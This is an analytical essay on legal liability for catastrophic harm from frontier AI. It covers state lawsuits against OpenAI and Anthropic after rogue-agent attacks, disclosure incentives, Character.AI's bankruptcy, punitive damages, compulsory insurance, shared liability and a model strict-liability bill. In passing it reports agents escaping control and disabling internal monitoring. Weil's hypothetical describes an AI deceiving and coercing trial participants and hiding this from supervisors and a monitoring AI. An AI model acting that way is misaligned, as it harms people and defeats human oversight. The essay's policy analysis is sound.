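Developers may also have wanted to prevent or influence strict regulation. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses," according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In September, Altman called for federal regulation. But strict federal rules didn't look imminent, since Trump had dismissed the industry leaders' fears as a "hoax," according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential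 risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

Some employees wanted more caution. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI staff who see a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term." A former Anthropic researcher has warned that AI could grow "smart enough to kill us," according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. These warnings don't show that the staff persuaded anyone to pause.

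None of the states in the table is suing Anthropic, yet it also paused training and halted evaluations, so a developer doesn't need to be facing a lawsuit to do this. But both companies faced the same public alarm and the same federal inquiry, so the effects of the alarm and the inquiry can't be separated. The companies' own explanations don't settle the matter either, because a company that expects to end up in court has a strong incentive to present a pause as responsible behavior.

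The lawsuits may still change conduct later. A penalty against OpenAI might also make its competitors more careful, as fines did among paper mills. Spending is one way to tell whether a change has lasted. Anthropic said that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July. A sustained rise in that share would be better evidence of lasting change than a pause of a few weeks.

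### Whether the developers' reputations suffered

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, when the attacks became public. If any customers left because of the incidents, new business more than replaced them. But demand was growing so fast that revenue could have risen this much even if the incidents lost Anthropic a lot of business. Nobody can observe what third-quarter revenue would have been without the incidents, but if it would have been $19 billion, they cost Anthropic about $2 billion.

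Investors don't seem to have been deterred either. Florida's complaint in June put OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion, and the latest reported figure is $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's valuation roughly doubled between the spring and its stock market debut, which came three days after California sued OpenAI. As with revenue, these valuations might have risen more without the incidents.

Both companies were private in July, so they had no daily share price on which to base an event study. The share prices of listed companies that own parts of them are a poor substitute. If the attack had cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or $85 billion, Microsoft's 27% stake would have lost about $23 billion. That is around 1% of Microsoft's own value, too little for an event study to detect reliably.

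In February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% in a day, losing about $100 billion in value, after a factual error appeared in an advertisement for its chatbot Bard. The American market as a whole fell about 1% that day. The error hadn't hurt anyone, but investors seem to have feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft. One day's fall is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors may care more about whether a developer looks competitive than about whether it harms outsiders.

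Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can measure how its share price reacts to each new incident, including whether an incident at OpenAI raises or lowers it. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. If so, the threat of reputational loss deters each developer less than it should. For example, if an attack cost each of five developers $20 billion, the developer responsible would bear only a fifth of the industry's $100 billion loss.

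Competition for customers could have the opposite effect. Anthropic told investors it believes that the market will reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI systems.

Bad publicity may matter more in politics than in the market. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control. Many of these people presumably use chatbots anyway, but they also elect most of the attorneys general who decide whether to sue.

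### Whether lawsuits discourage disclosure

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, published reports about it and told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control. Bonta then cited that number in his lawsuit. Other developers may conclude that they should investigate and admit less, the perverse effect that Arlen found with large corporate fines.

Suppose that disclosing an incident leads to a lawsuit that costs a developer $100 million, and that a concealed incident has a 20% chance of being exposed. Concealing it is cheaper on average unless exposure would cost the developer more than $500 million. SB 53's penalty for failing to report a serious incident is too small to make much difference.

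But OpenAI probably couldn't have kept the July attack secret, since Hugging Face already knew about it. California and the EU also require developers to report serious incidents. Bonta objects both to OpenAI's testing and to its response to his subpoenas, which he says contained little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he wins, other developers may decide that withholding information is riskier than providing it.

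So far, legal pressure hasn't stopped OpenAI from publishing bad news about its models, though outsiders can't know what it decided not to publish. On September 16, it promised to lean toward disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain." In early October, after Bonta served his subpoena, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. About a month later, after eight more states sued, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

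Lawsuits seem most likely to discourage developers from disclosing incidents that no outsider would notice, such as an AI agent misbehaving inside a developer's own network. Prosecutors could reduce this risk by being more lenient with developers that report themselves, as Arlen and Kraakman proposed for firms in general.

Developers may also become more reluctant to let outsiders investigate. NDTV Profit reports that the FTC is likely to examine METR, a research group that published an independent report on the Hugging Face attack. Developers have a reason to invite fewer outside investigators if regulators can later demand the documents those investigators produce.

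OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Virkkunen says that the Commission has learned of some other incidents from the press, and that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Penalties for not reporting incidents can't make a company report one it hasn't noticed, so the law would have to penalize developers for failing to monitor their agents, whether or not an attack follows.

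## Whether liability can be made to cover catastrophic AI harm

OpenAI could easily pay the $2.035 billion that Oregon wants, but it couldn't pay for the harm from a pandemic. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic, at its offer price, and OpenAI, at its latest reported valuation, are together worth about $2.35 trillion, or 15% of that. They would be worth far less after causing such a disaster. Several proposals try to make developers take account of harm they couldn't pay for.

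### What happened to claims against Character.AI

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, which is not a frontier developer, shows how claims fare when an AI company runs out of money. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Families sued it, alleging that the chatbots exposed children to sexualized conversations and contributed to two suicides. On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which holds off creditors while a company reorganizes or sells its assets.

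Character.AI partly blamed its bankruptcy on legal troubles. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that cites high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." But the news site 404 Media, citing the chief executive's declaration, reported that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January through August, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million in any month, so it would have lost more than $4 million a month even without the lawsuits. The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy and may have made it harder to raise money, but they don't seem to have been the main cause.

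In January, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in principle to settle with five families. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that the settlements were neither final nor paid when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy can also halt lawsuits against the company, but it does not automatically halt those against other defendants such as Google.

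Creditors now depend on what the company can sell. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that it listed both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a license to the company's technology, and that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, has offered $24.7 million in cash for the app. If the debts came to $80 million and the company had nothing else to sell, the $44.7 million from the two deals would cover at most 56% of them, and lawyers, bankers and any secured lenders would be paid first.

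The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances." If the court agrees, the buyers won't inherit the families' claims. State attorneys general oppose the sales, mainly because of the users' private chats. On December 3, they asked the judge to delay the next week's hearing by seven days (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

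Google rehired Character.AI's founders in August 2024 as part of a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, much of which went to Character.AI's shareholders. The first family sued two months later. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names both founders as defendants, but no court has found either of them liable. The families may now be able to recover more from a rich co-defendant such as Google than from the company that ran the chatbots.

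### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that no court could enforce an award for it. He would make developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens, by having courts add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have become one.

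In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, then hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 people, at $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

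0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each victim therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Whether $2 billion is enough depends on how often such accidents happen. If a system with this flaw has only a 10% chance of causing an accident that leads to a lawsuit, the developer expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it creates. The remedy is the same as for an offender who often escapes detection. If c is the chance of catastrophe, H the harm it would do and w the chance of a warning accident, punitive damages should be

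c × H / w

which here is $2 billion ÷ 0.1 = $20 billion.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could halve the chance of catastrophe, from 0.2% to 0.1%, by spending $300 million. This would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. It would also save the developer $50 million on average, because the developer would be less likely to lose its $50 billion. If courts could tell that the system had become safer, they would also halve the punitive damages.

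| Punitive damages without the precaution | What the precaution saves the developer on average | Does it pay $300m? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | No |
| $2bn | $150m | No |
| $20bn | $1.05bn | Yes |

This stops working when warnings are rare. If only one such system in a thousand caused a smaller accident first, the right award would be $2 trillion, which nobody could collect. For this developer to be able to pay, warnings would have to occur at least 4% of the time. At that rate the award would be $2 billion ÷ 0.04, or all of the developer's $50 billion.

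Weil accepts that his plan works badly if warnings are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to expect that. The more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California give him some support, since they suggest that agents often fail in small ways first. But victims can sue only if they have suffered a loss, and many of those failures may not have hurt anyone. The failures are also poor evidence about other dangers, since a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon might not cause a small outbreak before a large one.

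Weil also acknowledges that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do nothing to prevent large ones. A developer might train its agents never to lie to clinical trial participants. That would prevent the lawsuit in his example, but the agents might still deceive their supervisors when more was at stake, and without the lawsuit the developer would have less warning of this.

### Asking a jury to estimate a catastrophe

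The award also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can observe. If that probability is 2% instead of 0.2%, the award rises from $2 billion to $20 billion, and if it is 0.02%, the award falls to $200 million. Each side's experts might easily disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred.

Weil replies that any policy for reducing these risks relies on an estimate of their size, stated or not. A jury at least knows how the system failed, which a regulator writing rules in advance does not. This is a good argument against the view that regulation avoids the problem, but a regulator can often use a rougher estimate than a jury can. The $300 million precaution is worth requiring whenever the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is above 0.06%. A regulator who can't tell 0.2% from 2% would therefore still make the same decision, while a jury that confuses the two gets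 the damages wrong by a factor of ten.

American law would have to change as well. Victims of an AI accident could seldom prove the malice or recklessness that courts usually require for punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards far above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and Weil's $2 billion is 200 times the ordinary damages. He has some support from a 1993 case in which the Court upheld an award of 526 times the damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But that defendant had acted in bad faith. A state could drop the requirement of malice, as Weil proposes, but the constitutional limit on the size of awards would still apply.

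A developer might also go bankrupt before paying damages. If a company such as Character.AI were liquidated, American bankruptcy law would put its ordinary creditors ahead of anyone owed punitive damages.

### Liability as the main rule

Despite these difficulties, Weil rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. He thinks the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that liability is the most direct way to make them pay.

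He contrasts AI with carbon dioxide, which suits a tax because each ton does roughly the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power plant. In his view, it is hard to estimate in advance how much danger a new AI model adds, but investigators can often trace harm to a particular system afterwards.

Weil expects regulators, who know less than the developers, to make some rules too strict and others too lax. Where a rule is clearly worthwhile, a developer that expected to pay for the harm would probably follow it anyway. Rules tend to require known precautions, while strict liability gives developers a reason to invent better ones. He would encourage beneficial uses of AI with grants and prizes instead of excusing developers from paying for part of the harm.

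Van der Merwe and colleagues object that courts develop the law slowly. Weil wants legislatures to settle the rules now, because developers respond to damages they expect as well as damages they have paid. This answers the objection about speed, but damages for the largest disasters would still be uncollectible, so for those his case depends on warning accidents or insurance.

Weil also concedes that lawsuits cannot cover some harms. Suppose Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI rushes out its next system in response, and that system causes an accident. No court would hold Meta liable, even if the accident would not have happened without Meta's release. For this reason, Weil suggests that direct regulation of openly published models may be necessary.

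### Compulsory insurance

To deal with developers who underestimate the danger, Weil would require liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Developers could release a model only if they persuaded an insurer to cover them, or investors to set aside enough money instead.

An insurance premium, unlike damages, is due before any accident. If the law required $10 billion of cover and an insurer estimated a 1% chance each year of paying the full amount, the annual premium would be at least $100 million. A developer that convinced the insurer it had halved the risk would save $50 million a year. The insurer doesn't share a founder's ambition to be first, so it has less reason to be optimistic about the risk. Punitive damages would need separate treatment, because some states, including California and New York, don't allow companies to insure against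 them.

Insurers seem reluctant to take on this risk. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source said the amount was much lower. The next month, the paper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general business policies. By 2025, a few specialist insurers had begun to sell AI cover, but with limits in the tens of millions of dollars rather than billions.

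Insurers have reason to be cautious. A house fire in one town doesn't make a fire in another more likely, so an insurer with many customers can predict its losses fairly well. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. In 2025, the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held less than $1 trillion of capital in total, so they couldn't cover the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's example.

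American nuclear power faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Private insurers offered at most $60 million per plant, far less than a bad accident might cost. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the total. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion altogether. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide who pays the rest. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, roughly twelve times what American reactor owners would have to contribute.

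Weil thinks this would be a bad approach for AI. A cap helps ensure victims get something, but it removes the operator's financial reason to prevent the worst accidents. That may be tolerable for reactors, which he believes rules can make safe, but not for frontier AI. Without a cap, however, a law might require coverage that nobody sells, which would in effect ban the riskiest models. Weil's argument implies that such a ban would sometimes be right. Developers would certainly fight it, and a legislature under pressure might well adopt a cap, as Congress did in 1957.

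### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that if an AI developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other developers should cover the rest, each in proportion to the risk it posed. The proposal follows the system American states use when an insurance company fails, in which the surviving insurers pay its customers. The second layer of nuclear insurance works in much the same way.

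Imagine five developers that can each pay up to $200 billion, and that each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Each creates $1 billion of expected harm but expects to pay only $200 million. Under Friedman's plan, each would also owe $200 billion if any of the other four caused a disaster:

4 × 0.1% × $200 billion = $800 million

The five together now expect to pay for all the harm they risk.

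That doesn't by itself make any of them more careful. If one of them could spend $300 million to halve its risk and prevent $500 million of expected harm, it would save only $100 million of its own money, as before, because its rivals would pay the rest. The plan works only if those rivals, who would save $400 million between them, persuade or pay the developer to take the precaution. Friedman suggests that developers could insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and charge careless members more. That would solve the problem in the example if the pool could identify careless members and no developer could save money by staying out.

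The formula for each developer's share could also weaken the incentive to reduce risk. Friedman suggests basing the share on computing power, model size and AI revenue, because these are fairly easy to measure. But a developer would then pay less for training a smaller model and no less for confining its agents more securely.

Nuclear power is encouraging evidence that companies can police each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because they believed that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. In 1987, federal regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room staff had slept on duty. The institute sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the chairman and president left in 1988. But most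 nuclear utilities had local monopolies, so they could share safety information without losing customers to each other, whereas AI developers compete directly and guard their methods.

Evidence from the insurance industry is less encouraging. Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found in 1997 that insurers owned by shareholders made riskier investments after states introduced these shared guarantees. Any monitoring by competitors was not enough to prevent this. Friedman's main safeguard against such behavior is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before the others pay. He would consider exceptions for a developer whose survival was important for safety, perhaps by giving it a loan. Exceptions might keep valuable researchers at work, but they would also give every developer a reason to argue that it was indispensable.

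Rivals that meet to discuss safety might also agree to raise prices or keep out newcomers. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would survive antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption would be hard to draft, because an agreement that nobody releases a model until it passes certain tests could prevent a disaster but could also delay a new competitor for a year. After an accident, rivals might also help the responsible developer dispute the cause, because they owe less if it wins in court.

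### Strict liability in a model bill

None of these ideas has much effect if victims can't win a lawsuit. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangers from AI, describes a bill it has drafted for legislatures to adopt. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model was defective. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted on its own.

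Under the bill, harm counts as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does at least $1 billion of damage to property or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The total can come from one event or from any 12-month period. The bill covers only general-purpose models powerful enough to cause such harm and trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so it applies to few companies. Victims could sue individually or as a class, up to six years after discovering the injury. State attorneys general could seek penalties.

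The bill would be most useful for disasters that a developer could pay for. Anthropic could cover a disaster costing $5 billion out of its cash, so strict liability would give it a reason to prevent one. For a disaster costing $5 trillion, the bill would make it easier to win a judgment but not to collect the money. The bill would also do little about the smaller accidents that Weil's plan depends on. An accident that killed 60 people and did $200 million of damage would usually fall below the bill's thresholds, so victims would have to rely on existing law.

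Open models are a likely point of dispute. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by anyone who used or modified them. It can't recall the weights or watch how strangers use them. Critics can argue that few companies would publish a powerful model on those terms, giving a handful of closed developers more control. Foreign developers might also keep publishing models beyond the reach of American courts. Supporters can reply that a developer who can't undo a release should be especially careful beforehand. Both arguments seem right. Which is stronger depends on how much an open model adds to what a criminal could already do, and that will vary by model.

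The bill exempts customers, ordinary users and universities from strict liability. The Future of Life Institute objects to developers using contracts to pass liability to small businesses that can't test or repair the model, and the bill would cancel any contract that made a customer reimburse a frontier developer. But customers can sometimes prevent an accident more cheaply than anyone else. For example, a water company that gives an agent control of its pumps might prevent a disaster by paying a human operator a $50,000 salary to stay on duty, as the developer instructed. If the company ignored that instruction, victims could still sue it for negligence, since the bill leaves existing law in place. But only the developer would be strictly liable, and it would have to protect itself by charging careless customers more or refusing to serve them.

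### Bills aimed at people and operations

A claim against the company may barely affect a chief executive who owns no shares in it, or a founder who cares more about leading the field than about money. Some bills in Congress go beyond damages. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill on hacking by AI agents. The existing federal law against intentionally breaking into a computer is hard to apply if an agent does it and nobody at the company meant it to. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar includes prison terms of up to 20 years. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on daily penalties.

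These are still bills, and any that Congress hasn't passed by January 2027, when its new members take their seats, will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump can veto what they pass.

Daily penalties are well suited to enforcing an order to stop, because the total keeps rising until the company obeys. The daily penalty would have to exceed what the company gains from another day of operation. OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day, so a few million dollars a day might not be enough to make it shut down a profitable system.

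Prison affects even an executive who has no shares and plenty of insurance, or a founder whom no board can dismiss. At a frontier developer, a few people decide whether to release a model, so it may be easier to establish who was responsible than in the kind of company Coffee described, where bad news from the factory doesn't reach the head office.

But a long sentence for causing a catastrophe may deter less than it appears to. Take a release with a 0.2% chance of disaster, after which prosecutors would have a 25% chance of convicting the chief executive. On average, a 20-year sentence costs her

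0.002 × 0.25 × 20 years = 0.01 years

which is less than four days. A one-year sentence for falsifying a safety report, with a 10% chance of conviction, averages more than five weeks. Few people weigh prison so coldly, and the thought of 20 years may frighten her out of all proportion to the odds. Still, the example suggests punishing dishonesty and disobedience before an accident, as the law already could if Zuckerberg falsely certified Meta's privacy compliance.

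As in other industries, fear of prison could also lead executives to avoid learning bad news, and discourage careful people from taking the job. Requiring safety tests and punishing people who conceal the results would make executives less able to avoid bad news, but probably wouldn't stop them entirely.

Another objection, which applies particularly to AI, is that executives would probably die along with everyone else in the worst catastrophes, so they already face a personal penalty greater than any court could impose. If that hasn't made them stop, they may think the risk is small or that a rival would be more dangerous. The threat of prison doesn't change either belief, but it could still influence their decisions about smaller disasters, which they would survive.

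### When nobody is left to collect

After human extinction, or a collapse so complete that no courts remain, nobody can be penalized, so the expected penalty is zero. It would still be zero if the fine were a thousand times larger, if the law added a prison sentence, or if the developer's rivals had to pay.

A law can therefore affect the financial incentive to risk such a disaster only by making the developer pay, or stop, beforehand. It can require the developer to buy insurance, punish it for omitting a precaution, refuse it permission for a release or, as Weil proposes, charge it for the danger that a smaller accident reveals. All of these work only if somebody recognizes the danger before the disaster. If the disaster is the developer's first serious failure, only measures already in force can help.
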